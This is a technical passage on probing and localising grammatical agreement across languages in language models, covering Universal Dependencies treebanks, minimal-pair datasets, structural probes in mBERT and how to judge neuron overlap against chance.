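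The current release of Universal Dependencies (UD), from May 2026, contains 2,337,062 sentences and about 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). The previous release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*), and the current one probably covers slightly more, since the number has risen with every release. UD divides text into words differently from how a model divides it into tokens. UD treats "don't" as two words, and a model may split a long Turkish verb into several tokens, so researchers have to match tokens to UD words before they can say which activation belongs to which word.

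UD's trees look alike partly because its designers chose analyses that work across languages. In "The cat is an animal", UD makes "animal" the main word and attaches both "cat" and "is" to it. Russian normally has no verb in such a sentence, so this choice gives English and Russian the same subject relation. But training on raw text doesn't require a model to use this analysis.

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, checked how often an attention head in BERT attends most strongly from one word to the word that UD links with it. The heads matched the annotation better when it treated "is" as the main word. They also differed from UD on "there" in "there is a spoon", which UD does not count as a subject, and on lists such as "apples, oranges and pears", where UD attaches every later item to the first. When the researchers changed the annotation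 on these three points, the best combination of up to four heads in the English model found a verb's subject 76.0% of the time. The figure under the original scheme was 70.1%, which would have made the model's grammar look weaker.

### Uneven treebanks

The treebanks in Universal Dependencies draw on very different texts, including the royal inscriptions of Neo-Assyrian kings, Chinese patent claims, essays by learners of Mandarin and just 100 sentences in Swiss German dialects. If a probe trained on English web text does badly on one of these treebanks, the cause may be the type of text rather than the language.

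Chen (2026), in *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?*, computed the average dependency distance for two treebanks in each of 38 languages, with between 774 and 175,000 usable sentences per treebank. Dependency distance is how far a word is from its head. In "The man near the cabinet sleeps", "man" is four words away from "sleeps", and the average over all five links is (1 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 3)/5 = 2.2. Two treebanks of the same language differed by 0.19 words on average, while the middle half of the languages lay within about 0.28 words of each other. Switching to the other treebank reversed the order of 39.5% of language pairs, or 28.7% after adjusting for sentence length.

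Larger samples would not remove the problem, because the differences were much bigger than those between random samples of 500 sentences. Only the Arabic, Armenian and Italian pairs matched in period, genre and the other properties that Chen checked. One Irish treebank has mixed genres, for example, while the other consists of tweets. Still, in all 76 treebanks, words were closer to their heads than they would be in random order. Interpretability studies rarely measure dependency distance, so the 39.5% figure does not apply to them. But ranking languages by how well a probe transfers has the same problem if each language has only one treebank.

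Annotators also apply the scheme differently. Zeldes and Schneider (2023), in *Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, compared EWT and GUM, the two largest English treebanks. The head of "Hong Kong" is "Kong" in EWT and "Hong" in GUM. The "3" in "Page 3" is a numeric modifier in EWT but has a catch-all label in GUM, where the numeric label is reserved for counts, as in "3 pages". A parser trained on EWT got the head and label right for 90.9% of the words in EWT's test set, compared with 84.3% for one trained on GUM. On GUM's test set, the GUM parser scored 89.5% and the EWT parser 84.7%.

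These gaps of 5 to 7 points arose without any change of language. Genre accounts for some of them, and the treebanks have grown more alike over successive releases, but if a probe loses 5 points between an English and a French treebank, the change of language may not be the cause. Annotators can also apply the same label differently in different languages. Zeldes and Schneider cite a 2018 study by Bouma and colleagues that found this in comparable cases for the label given to words like "there" in "there is a spoon".

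Researchers can avoid differences of genre by using the Parallel Universal Dependencies treebanks, which contain translations of the same sentences. However, these treebanks have only 1,000 sentences per language, and translated text may keep some of the structure of the original.

### Turning treebank sentences into minimal pairs

A treebank is enough to train a probe, but activation patching needs minimal pairs. A treebank that contains "The boys walk" is unlikely to also contain "The boy walks", and two unrelated sentences would differ in vocabulary, length and topic as well as in grammatical number.

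*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) generates pairs automatically by combining UD with UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables for 183 languages. Each UniMorph entry lists a dictionary form, an inflected form and its features. "Saw", for instance, has separate entries as the past tense of "see", as a noun and as a verb in its own right. Only 81 of the UniMorph languages are also in UD, so Jumelet and colleagues added 61 languages by building further tables from the UD annotations.

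Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Extract.** They search the treebanks for a finite verb with a subject, which finds "The boys walk". They leave out sentences with marked typos or foreign words, and subjects joined by a conjunction, such as "the boy and the girls", because the parts may differ in number.
2. **Validate.** They check that the language requires agreement here, by counting how often subject and verb match in the treebanks. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural in 98.9% of Dutch cases but only 16.1% of Turkish ones. "Oğlanlar yürüyor", with a singular verb, is correct Turkish and in fact the more common form, so a model that preferred it would not be making a mistake.
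3. **Inflect.** They look up "walk" in the tables, find the form that differs only in number, and put it into the sentence. This gives the ungrammatical "The boys walks". Some sentences yield several pairs: "He is" can become "He are" or "He am".
4. **Balance.** They keep at most 100 pairs for each condition (such as plural subjects before the verb) and favour unusual sentences when they choose them.

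To validate each condition, Jumelet and colleagues test statistically whether its rate of matching is above or below 90%. They drop a condition if its rate is clearly below 90%, which removes plural subjects in Turkish. Turkish singular subjects stay, because their verbs are singular 97.5% of the time and "Oğlan yürüyorlar" ("the boy walk") is wrong. If the data are too sparse to decide, they keep the condition but mark it as uncertain. In 14 of the 101 languages in the final set, no condition passed the test, so their pairs need more caution.

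The balancing step weights each sentence by one divided by the product of the frequencies of its properties. Suppose 80% of the sentences in a condition have the verb right after the subject, and half have "are" as the verb. A sentence with both properties gets a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5. A sentence with a distant verb (20%) and a verb form that makes up 2% of the total gets a weight of 1/(0.2 × 0.02) = 250, so the first draw is 100 times as likely to pick it. Without this step, short sentences with "is" and "are" would dominate the sample.

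Balancing cuts the number of pairs from 1.4 million to 128,321. Jumelet and colleagues could only spot-check the results, and their test is too coarse for some agreement rules. For example, a French participle agrees with its subject after *être* ("elles sont montées") but not after *avoir* ("elles ont monté"), and the test accounts only for word order.

A more basic limitation of MultiBLiMP for localisation is that its pairs change the verb. "The boys walk" and "The boys walks" are identical up to the verb, so when a GPT-type model predicts that verb, its activations are the same for both sentences and there is no difference to patch. Patching needs pairs that change the subject, such as "The boys" and "The boy", with "walk" and "walks" as the competing answers. Such pairs are harder to produce automatically because changing the subject often means changing other words too. When Italian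 "l'uomo" (the man) becomes "gli uomini" (the men), for example, the article changes as well as the noun.

MultiBLiMP is more useful for checking whether a model has learned agreement in a language before looking for the mechanism. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The two best multilingual models that Jumelet and colleagues tested, Llama-3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, passed 90.2% of items on average, but only about 80% in the languages with the least text on the web. In those languages, a localisation that includes every item would mix the model's successes with its errors.

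### Templates and translations

Most patching experiments on grammar therefore use sentences that researchers write themselves. A template is a sentence frame with slots and a list of words for each slot. For number agreement, Boguraev and colleagues have slots for a subject, a preposition, a second noun and the verb, as in "The man/men – near – the cabinet – is/are". The Italian and Bulgarian templates have the same slots in the same order, so a researcher can compare what happens at "near" and at "vicino alla". Templates also work for constructions that don't involve verb endings. Another template from Boguraev and colleagues contrasts "I know that she saw", which needs an object such as "the cat", with "I know what she saw", which is complete.

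Even hand-written slots do not always line up across languages. German and Dutch put the verb at the end of an embedded clause, so Boguraev and colleagues had to leave out the verb position in the "what she saw" sentences for these two languages. In French, "que" and "il" merge into "qu'il", which can put two slots into one token.

Matched vocabulary creates another difficulty. If every language has the pair "man/men", a direction found in English might work in Italian because the model links "men" to its translation "uomini", not because the direction represents plurality in general. Boguraev and colleagues raise this possibility. To check it, they kept the sentences but asked for different grammatical continuations, and transfer mostly stayed above the controls. They could not do this for pronoun gender because no other suitable continuations exist across the languages.

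Gidi and colleagues give up naturalness almost entirely by inserting verbs from UniMorph into one frame, "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and having the model supply the ending. The frame keeps each word in the same position in both members of a pair, and they use only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Because little had to be written by hand, they could cover 29 languages. But the prompt resembles a page from a grammar book, and a model might complete it by drawing on a memorised table instead of the mechanism it uses for agreement in ordinary sentences. Testing the resulting heads on sentences such as those of Boguraev and colleagues would show whether the heads matter there too.

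For CLAMS, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2020, native speakers translated an English set of agreement sentences into French, German, Hebrew and Russian wherever the construction existed. Translation keeps the meaning constant across languages, which neither treebanks nor independent templates guarantee, but it limits the set to constructions that English has. In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues took sentences from UD in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian and replaced the content words with others of the same class, so that a model could not use the meaning to guess the verb.

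Minimal-pair sets built for a single language cover more of its grammar. According to *RuBLiMP* (2024), the Chinese set SLING includes classifier–noun agreement and aspect among its phenomena, and JBLiMP covers eleven phenomena in Japanese, with examples from linguistics publications. Translated English agreement sentences would never test classifiers, which are words that Chinese requires between a number and a noun. The right classifier depends on the noun.

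| Design | Naturalness | Control | Languages | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank sentences with a changed verb (MultiBLiMP) | Real sentences | Low: length and vocabulary vary | 101 | Agreement in number, person and gender |
| Hand-written templates (Boguraev and colleagues) | Simple, repetitive sentences | High: slots mostly line up | 15 | Number, pronoun gender and "what she saw" |
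| One frame with UniMorph verbs (Gidi and colleagues) | Artificial | Very high | 29 | Verb conjugation |
| Translated sentences (CLAMS) | Simple sentences | High: same meaning across languages | 5 | Subject–verb agreement |
| Examples from linguistics publications (JBLiMP) | Chosen to illustrate a rule | Varies by example | 1 | Eleven phenomena in Japanese |

The templates of Boguraev and colleagues are the best compromise for patching, because they are recognisable sentences that can still be compared position by position. MultiBLiMP can then test whether the model also handles agreement in real text.

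### When a language lacks the phenomenon

Chinese verbs do not change with their subject. "I walk" and "he walks" use the same verb form, so there are no two competing answers, which patching requires. If the researcher enters the same token for both answers, the logit difference is 0 in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, and the recovery formula gives 0/0.

Gidi and colleagues use a second measure, how far a patch raises the logit of the correct form, so that they can include Chinese and three other languages without agreement in the tested contrasts. If the logit of the Chinese verb is 5.0 after "I" and 4.6 after "he", and patching one head raises it from 4.6 to 4.9, the head scores 0.3. It earns that score by passing on something about the pronoun that makes the verb a little more likely, not by producing agreement. The correct Chinese verb in this frame already appears in the prompt,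 so a head that copies earlier words could account for most of the increase.

If the Chinese map then differs from the Italian one, the model is doing two different tasks, so the difference is not evidence of a separate mechanism for agreement in Chinese. It also does not rule out a shared representation of number. The model may well represent that a Chinese subject refers to several people, perhaps even in the direction it uses for Italian plurals, but no verb ending would show this. Better test sentences cannot solve the problem, because Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects in number.

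The same gap can occur within a language that has agreement. English changes the verb in only two of the four contrasts that Gidi and colleagues test. "I walk" differs from "she walks", and "she walks" from "they walk", but "I walk" and "you walk" have the same verb. Researchers therefore have to determine whether a test is possible for each contrast rather than for each language. This makes English useful, since they can compare contrasts with and without a verb change within one language.

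A comparison of English and Chinese has to use a distinction that both languages mark, such as "he" and "she", which have different characters in written Chinese. The more phenomena a study requires all its languages to share, the more similar those languages will be. Boguraev and colleagues have templates in fifteen languages, but only the core set of English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian appears in all three constructions. All seven are Indo-European, so even complete transfer among them would not show whether models use the same components for Turkish or Korean.

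## Probes trained in one language and tested in another

A language model's activations may contain information about which words Universal Dependencies (UD) links together, even though the model isn't given those links in training. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or linear map that predicts the annotation from the activations, and score it on new sentences. If a probe trained on an English treebank also works on Finnish sentences, the model represents at least some grammatical information in a similar way in both languages. The best-known cross-language results are from 2020 and 2021 and use mBERT.

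### Tree distance as vector distance

In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" comes right before "was", but it was the chef who was out of food. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses this sentence to introduce tree distance, the number of links between two words in the parse tree. "Chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map $B$ that makes tree distances visible in a model's vectors. For two words with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, the distance according to the probe is

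$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring this as close as possible to the tree distance $d_T$, over all pairs of words in all training sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s^\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i^\ell, w_j^\ell) - d_B(h_i^\ell, h_j^\ell) \right|$$

where $|s^\ell|$ is the number of words in sentence $\ell$.

In "The boys walk", the syntax tree links "The" to "boys" and "boys" to "walk". Suppose the model's vectors are (0, 0, 5) for "The", (1, 0, −2) for "boys" and (1, 1, 3) for "walk", and that the third number has nothing to do with grammar. A map $B$ that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third recovers the tree.

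| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The – boys | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| boys – walk | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| The – walk | 2 | 6 | 2 |

"The" and "walk" seem to belong together before the map is applied, but joining the closest words afterwards, without forming a loop, gives the right tree. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of links that this procedure gets right. It ignores the type of each link and which word is the head.

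The distances have to be squared because plain distances cannot represent every tree. If a word has three dependents, each is one link from that word and two from each of the others, and no arrangement of points has those distances. Squared distances fit if the three links are at right angles to one another.

### Eleven languages in mBERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on mBERT in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. The first of their two baselines links each word to the next. The second is a probe on a version of mBERT that keeps the learned token and position vectors but has random weights in its attention layers. The table gives the UUAS averaged over all eleven languages and for two of them individually.

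| How the links are found | Average | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 47.9 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Probe on untrained mBERT | 52.9 | 57.4 | 41.1 |
| Probe trained on the test language | 76.8 | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| Probe trained on the best other language | 68.5 | 65.4 | 51.1 |
| Probe trained on the ten other languages | 70.4 | 68.9 | 51.3 |
| Probe trained on all eleven languages | 74.1 | 75.9 | 57.8 |

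A probe trained on the test language beat the stronger baseline by 22 points on average, and one trained only on other languages beat it by 15.5. About 70% of the gain therefore transferred from other languages, but for Chinese only about a third did.

Chi and colleagues picked the best source language after seeing the scores, and the results for individual language pairs are more mixed. In their full results, 22 of the 110 pairs fall below the stronger baseline for the test language. The probe trained on Arabic gets 47.2% of English links right, ten points less than the probe on untrained mBERT. That baseline probe was probably trained on English, which would make the comparison demanding. On their other measure, the correlation between predicted and true distances, only eight pairs fall below the baseline, and all eight involve Chinese. The rough shape of the tree seems to transfer more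 reliably than the individual links.

Chi and colleagues then examined the direction of each link by subtracting the dependent's vector from the head's after applying $B$. The probe had been trained only on distances, not on labels such as "subject", but when they plotted these differences, links with the same UD label tended to cluster together, even across languages. With untrained mBERT, many clusters consisted of a single word, such as "for".

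This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from inspecting plots. Chi and colleagues made the plots with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together in two dimensions, and a simpler projection showed no clear trends. They did not measure how well the clusters matched the labels. Some clusters also reflected position, with definite articles at the start of a sentence separate from other definite articles.

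### Subjects, objects and attention heads

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to tell subjects from objects in sentences like "The dog chased the lawyer", using mBERT's vectors for the nouns. For each of 24 languages, they took 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects from a UD treebank. At layer 10, classifiers trained in one language and tested in another were right 82.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

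Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested the classifiers on subjects of verbs without objects, as in "The lawyer laughed", which were not in the training data. English treats these nouns like any other subject. Basque gives them the same case as objects, a pattern known as ergative, and Hindi and Urdu follow this pattern in part. Classifiers trained on these three languages were more likely than the others to label such nouns as objects, even in other languages. They could not have learned this from the training labels, so mBERT's vectors must reflect something about the grammar of each language as a whole. But the result depends on only three languages, and the researchers call it somewhat noisy.

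The classifiers' labels also depended on meaning. Among nouns with the same grammatical role, animate ones were about 16 percentage points more likely to be labelled as subjects. For passive subjects, as in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", the classifiers gave the two labels nearly equal probability. The information that transfers is therefore partly about who acts. If subjects tend to be animate in all 24 languages, a classifier could transfer fairly well by relying on animacy alone.

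Limisiewicz and colleagues studied attention heads instead, so they could test whether a localisation is in the same place in different languages. They assigned up to four of mBERT's 144 heads to each UD relation, as they had done for the English model. Their baseline always chose the most common relative position for the relation, such as the next word. In English, the heads found 73.2% of the links on average across the main types of relation, compared with 52.8% for the baseline. In Turkish the figures were 68.0% and 60.0%, and in Korean the heads did worse than the baseline, with 32.4% against 41.8%.

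Limisiewicz and colleagues selected attention heads separately in each language, so they could count how many the languages shared. French and German shared two heads for linking adjectives to nouns, whereas two random sets of four heads would share only about 0.1 on average (4 × 4/144). But some of the adjective heads also linked auxiliaries and determiners to the words they depend on, so they may find the main word of any phrase. Heads for subjects were similar in most of the languages, with Japanese as an exception, and rarely served other relations, so they are better evidence that the model treats a particular relation the same way across languages.

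### Memorised words and shortcuts

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog", for example, might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

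"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested English probes on ELMo, an older type of network. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a random control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. When the task was to find each word's head, a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

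*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this design. The control gives a word the same label every time, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so it may be a trivial task that does not resemble language. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) nevertheless uses the same kind of control for word-class probes.

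Testing a probe in another language partly guards against memorisation, because memorised English words are little help in Finnish. Papadimitriou and colleagues use this argument to defend their classifiers, which have a hidden layer. But Chi and colleagues cite evidence that mBERT gives similar words in different languages similar vectors. A probe that had memorised "dog" as a likely subject might therefore treat its Finnish translation as one too. To test this, researchers could give each word and its translations the same random label, then check whether a probe trained on those labels in one language can predict them in another.

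Word order is another possible shortcut. Linking neighbouring words gets nearly half of all links right, so a probe that mostly does this will transfer to some extent between any two languages. Chi and colleagues trained probes on languages in which adjectives almost always come before the noun, then tested them on French, which has both orders. The probes found 84.3% of the links for adjectives before the noun and 86.2% for those after it, so they had not simply learned that the adjective comes first. But adjectives are usually next to their nouns in either order, so a probe that mostly links neighbouring words would also pass this test.

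Word order could also help to tell subjects from objects, because the subject usually comes first in both English and Turkish. It cannot fully explain the results, because passive subjects in English also come before the verb, and the classifiers did not clearly label them as subjects or objects. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), a study of English, recommends testing languages with freer word order. Long links that run in opposite directions in the two languages would be the hardest test.

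### Probing for a different tree

The score also depends on which kind of tree the probe is trained to predict. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared UD with SUD (Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies), which makes some function words, such as prepositions, heads. In "chased the cat from the room", UD links "chased" directly to "room", while SUD links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room". Finnish can express "from" with an ending on "room", so the English and Finnish trees match in UD but not in SUD.

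Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes on mBERT in 13 languages with both UD and SUD. On average, the probes got about 3 percentage points more links right with UD at layer 7, and 4 points more when they combined all the layers. The advantage exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but the probes did better with SUD in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Treebank size made little difference to the comparison. Full parsers built on mBERT did almost equally well with either scheme (89.9% with UD and 89.6% with SUD), so SUD trees are not simply harder to learn.

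SUD trees are taller than UD trees, averaging 5.9 links from the root to the furthest word compared with 4.2, and Kulmizev and colleagues found that the preference for UD was related to this difference. A probe that works on distances may simply do better on flatter trees, so the preference does not show that UD is the model's own grammar.

Kulmizev and colleagues did not test probes across languages. But UD's designers wanted trees to be parallel across languages, so probes probably appear to transfer better with UD than they would with SUD. Training and testing the probes of Chi and colleagues with both schemes would show how much of the transfer depends on the choice of scheme.

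### Current generative models

Treebank probes on newer generative models have mostly stayed within English. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used the English EWT treebank to train probes on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used it for 13 generative models. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) describes a probe that also identifies the type of a relation from the direction of the link. The probe scored 95% on a measure where chance is 50%, and exactly 50% on an untrained model. This quantifies the pattern that Chi and colleagues saw in their plots, although the newer probe was trained with labels. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026) uses treebanks across languages, but mainly with mBERT.

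Nobody seems to have trained a structural probe on one language's treebank and tested it on another's in a current generative model. The closest evidence comes from simpler probes, most of which separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested five models in six languages. In all five, fewer probes succeeded across languages than within one, but the drop varied greatly, and the Llama models shared the most between languages. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on English in Llama-3.2-1B transferred better than probes trained on other languages. This would fit a model whose representations are dominated by English, but each language had its own dataset, and these may differ in quality or difficulty. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026)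 reports that negation probes transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages in recent Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) shows that results from cross-language probes can easily mislead. Rahbar trained probes on XGLM-1.7B, an older multilingual generative model, using MultiBLiMP pairs in 17 languages. The probes classified agreement as correct or incorrect from the model's activations at the verb. Transfer worsened as the grammatical distance between two languages grew (correlation −0.66), which looks like evidence that similar languages share more in the model.

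But four of the probes failed even in the language they were trained in. Accuracy was 37.5% in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic, where guessing gives 50%. These are also four of the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample. A probe that cannot detect agreement errors in Turkish has learned nothing that could transfer to Basque. Without these four languages the correlation weakened to −0.47, and with only 13 languages left its size is very uncertain. Removing them also narrows the range of distances, which itself weakens a correlation, so Rahbar does not claim that the original trend was an artefact. He concludes that this design cannot separate the effect of distance from the quality of the probes.

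A probe can also score poorly in a second language even when both languages encode the feature along the same direction. Suppose an English probe reads +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and puts the boundary at 0. If the same direction gives +4 for plural subjects and +2 for singular ones in Italian, the probe labels every Italian subject as plural and scores 50%, although the direction separates the two perfectly. The structural probe avoids this problem because it compares words within a sentence, so a constant added to every vector cancels out.

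### Similar layout and actual use

When a probe transfers, the property it reads has a similar layout in both languages. This is close to the claim of interchangeability, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property. If a model encoded tree distances identically in English and Finnish, the probe would transfer perfectly even if no later layer used those distances. Chi and colleagues say that their methods cannot support causal claims, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* states the same limitation for newer models.

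Transfer also doesn't show that the same components produce the information in both languages. A probe reads the vector at one layer, which is the sum of everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added, so different heads could have written the same information in each language. A probe can also fail to transfer when the same component is used in both languages. The single head in the earlier toy model wrote to a different direction in each language, so an English probe on its output would fail in Italian.

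Rahbar tested causal influence by adding the direction from one language's probe to the activations while the model read another language. On average, this raised the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 2.85 nats more than a random direction of the same size, which multiplies the odds by about 17. Each of the 17 probes' directions had a larger effect than the random ones when averaged over the languages it was applied to, including the directions from the four probes that had failed in their own language. Unlike probe accuracy, the effect showed no reliable decline with distance (p = 0.155). Seventeen languages are too few to rule out a moderate decline, but the result means that transfer accuracy poorly predicts a direction's influence. Boguraev and colleagues instead choose directions by their effect on the model's predictions.

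## Comparing the neurons found in each language

A probe can transfer from English to Finnish even if different neurons do the work in each language. To find out whether the neurons are the same, researchers score every neuron in each language separately and compare the top scorers. For number agreement in English and Italian, the procedure is:

1. Score every neuron on English sentences, for instance by how far patching it moves the prediction from "is" towards "are".
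2. Score every neuron again on Italian sentences.
3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores in each language.
4. Count the neurons that are in both sets.

If two sets of $k$ neurons share $m$ neurons, their overlap is $m/k$. Some studies instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides $m$ by the number of distinct neurons across both sets, giving $m/(2k-m)$. If two sets of 20 neurons share 5, the overlap is 25% but the Jaccard similarity is 5/35, or 14%.

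High overlap supports only the claim that the languages use the same neurons, not that those neurons do the same thing in each language. A neuron can count as shared even if it is active after plural subjects in English and after singular ones in Italian.

The studies also use "neuron" inconsistently. In some, neurons are the intermediate values inside an MLP, while in others they are the positions in the vector passed from layer to layer, which are better called dimensions.

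### The chance level

Suppose a small model has 1,024 neurons and a researcher keeps 20 for English and 20 for Italian. If both sets were chosen at random, each English neuron would have a 20/1,024 chance of being in the Italian set, so the expected overlap would be 20 × 20/1,024, or about 0.4 neurons. Four shared neurons would be about ten times this chance level.

However, the top neurons are rarely spread evenly over the layers. If all 20 come from the same band of 128 neurons in both languages, two random sets would share about 3.1 neurons on average (20 × 20/128). An overlap of four is then barely above chance, and may show only that the model chooses verbs at a similar depth in both languages.

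A fair chance level therefore keeps the number of selected neurons in each layer fixed:

$$E[m] = \sum_l \frac{a_l\, b_l}{n_l}$$

Here layer $l$ has $n_l$ neurons, of which $a_l$ are in the English set and $b_l$ in the Italian set. Suppose there are two layers of 128 neurons each. If the English set has 12 neurons in the first layer and 8 in the second, and the Italian set has 10 in each, the expected overlap is (120 + 80)/128, or about 1.6. To test significance, a researcher can shuffle the selected neurons within each layer thousands of times and count how often the shuffled overlap is at least as large as the observed one.

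The maximum expected overlap is also below 100%. If the neuron sets found using two halves of the English sentences overlap by only 60%, a 50% overlap between English and Italian is close to the most the method could show.

### Dimensions that encode a grammatical feature

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) compared 43 languages using Universal Dependencies treebanks. They trained a linear probe to predict a feature, such as number or case, from varying subsets of the dimensions in a model's last layer. For each language, they then picked the 50 most informative dimensions one at a time. No dictionary form appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

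On average, two languages shared about 20% of these dimensions, or 10 out of 50. The vectors in mBERT have 768 dimensions, so two random sets of 50 would share about 50 × 50/768 = 3.3, or 6.5%. All the dimensions come from one layer, so differences between layers cannot inflate the overlap. For six of the 14 features, the table shows the percentage of language pairs with significant overlap in mBERT and in two sizes of XLM-R, another BERT-type model.

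| Feature | Language pairs | mBERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

Many pairs are not significant, even though the average overlap is three times the chance level, because there are so many comparisons. Two random sets of 50 dimensions share 7 or more about 4% of the time, so an overlap of 7 would be significant if there were only one pair to test. Among 666 pairs, chance alone would produce about 24 such overlaps. Stańczak and colleagues correct for this, and if the correction covers all the pairs for one feature, a pair needs about 12 shared dimensions to be significant. The threshold is lower for features with fewer pairs, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

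Related languages shared more dimensions than unrelated ones. XLM-R-large generally shared fewer than XLM-R-base, which Stańczak and colleagues attribute to the larger model having less need to reuse dimensions. But part of the drop comes from the larger model's 1,024-dimensional vectors, which lower the overlap expected by chance from 6.5% to 4.9%. For number and part of speech, a higher proportion of language pairs had significant overlap in XLM-R-large.

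### Neurons that change the verb

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, scored neurons by their effect on the verb, not by what a probe could read from them. In "The doctor near the cars ... it", the missing verb should be "observes". They patched in one neuron at a time from the plural version ("The doctors near the cars ...") and measured the relative change in the ratio

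$$y = \frac{p(\text{observe})}{p(\text{observes})}$$

If the ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the neuron's effect is 0.25/0.20 − 1 = 0.25. The comparison of English with French, German and Dutch used the 30 neurons with the largest average effect, from any layer.

The overlap between languages was significant for every sentence type in XGLM, a GPT-type model, but mostly not significant in mBERT. The exceptions in mBERT involved comparing sentences that contain a prepositional phrase, such as "near the cars", with other sentences in which words separate the subject from its verb. In both models, most of the top neurons were specific to one language, and different sentence types within a language shared far more neurons than different languages did.

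The contrast between the models is less clear than it sounds. Mueller and colleagues count 9,984 neurons in mBERT and calculate that two random sets of 30 share at least one neuron 8.6% of the time. The same calculation for XGLM's 25,600 neurons gives about 3.5%. A single shared neuron would therefore be significant at the 5% level in XGLM but not in mBERT. However, Mueller and colleagues also report that the overlaps were generally larger in XGLM.

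The calculation also doesn't account for layers. If all 30 neurons in each set came from the same 768-dimensional layer of mBERT, two random sets would share at least one neuron about 70% of the time.

Control tasks provide better evidence that these neurons are specific to agreement. In English, the agreement neurons hardly overlapped with those for common word pairs such as "police officer" or plausible descriptions such as "red apple", so they are unlikely to be neurons that help with every prediction.

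The top neurons do seem to depend on vocabulary. When Mueller and colleagues replaced the English nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the set of top neurons changed noticeably, although the grammar was the same. Across languages, the overlap was most prominent between English and French, although English is more closely related to German and Dutch. Mueller and colleagues note that English and French share many words and have similar word order.

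### Units that respond to an error

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for dimensions that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They ran each sentence of a minimal pair through the model and recorded the size of every dimension's activation, in every layer, at the last token. They then ranked the dimensions with a t-test and counted the top 1% as responsive.

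They first checked in English that these units matter by setting them to zero. This lowered accuracy on minimal pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B.

The comparison across languages used Gemma. Agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared 9.99% of their units on average, and those in English and Chinese shared 2.22%. The Chinese phenomena were classifiers and pronouns. Gemma has 34 layers of 2,560 dimensions, so the top 1% is 870 units. English therefore shared about 87 units with Russian and 19 with Chinese, while two random sets of that size would share about 9.

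This chance level is probably too low. In a separate analysis of attention and MLP outputs, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the final layers. If all 870 units in each language came from the last six layers, two random sets would share 5.7%. The residual stream also carries most values forward, so a dimension that responds in one layer will often respond in the next, and a single chance overlap can be counted several times.

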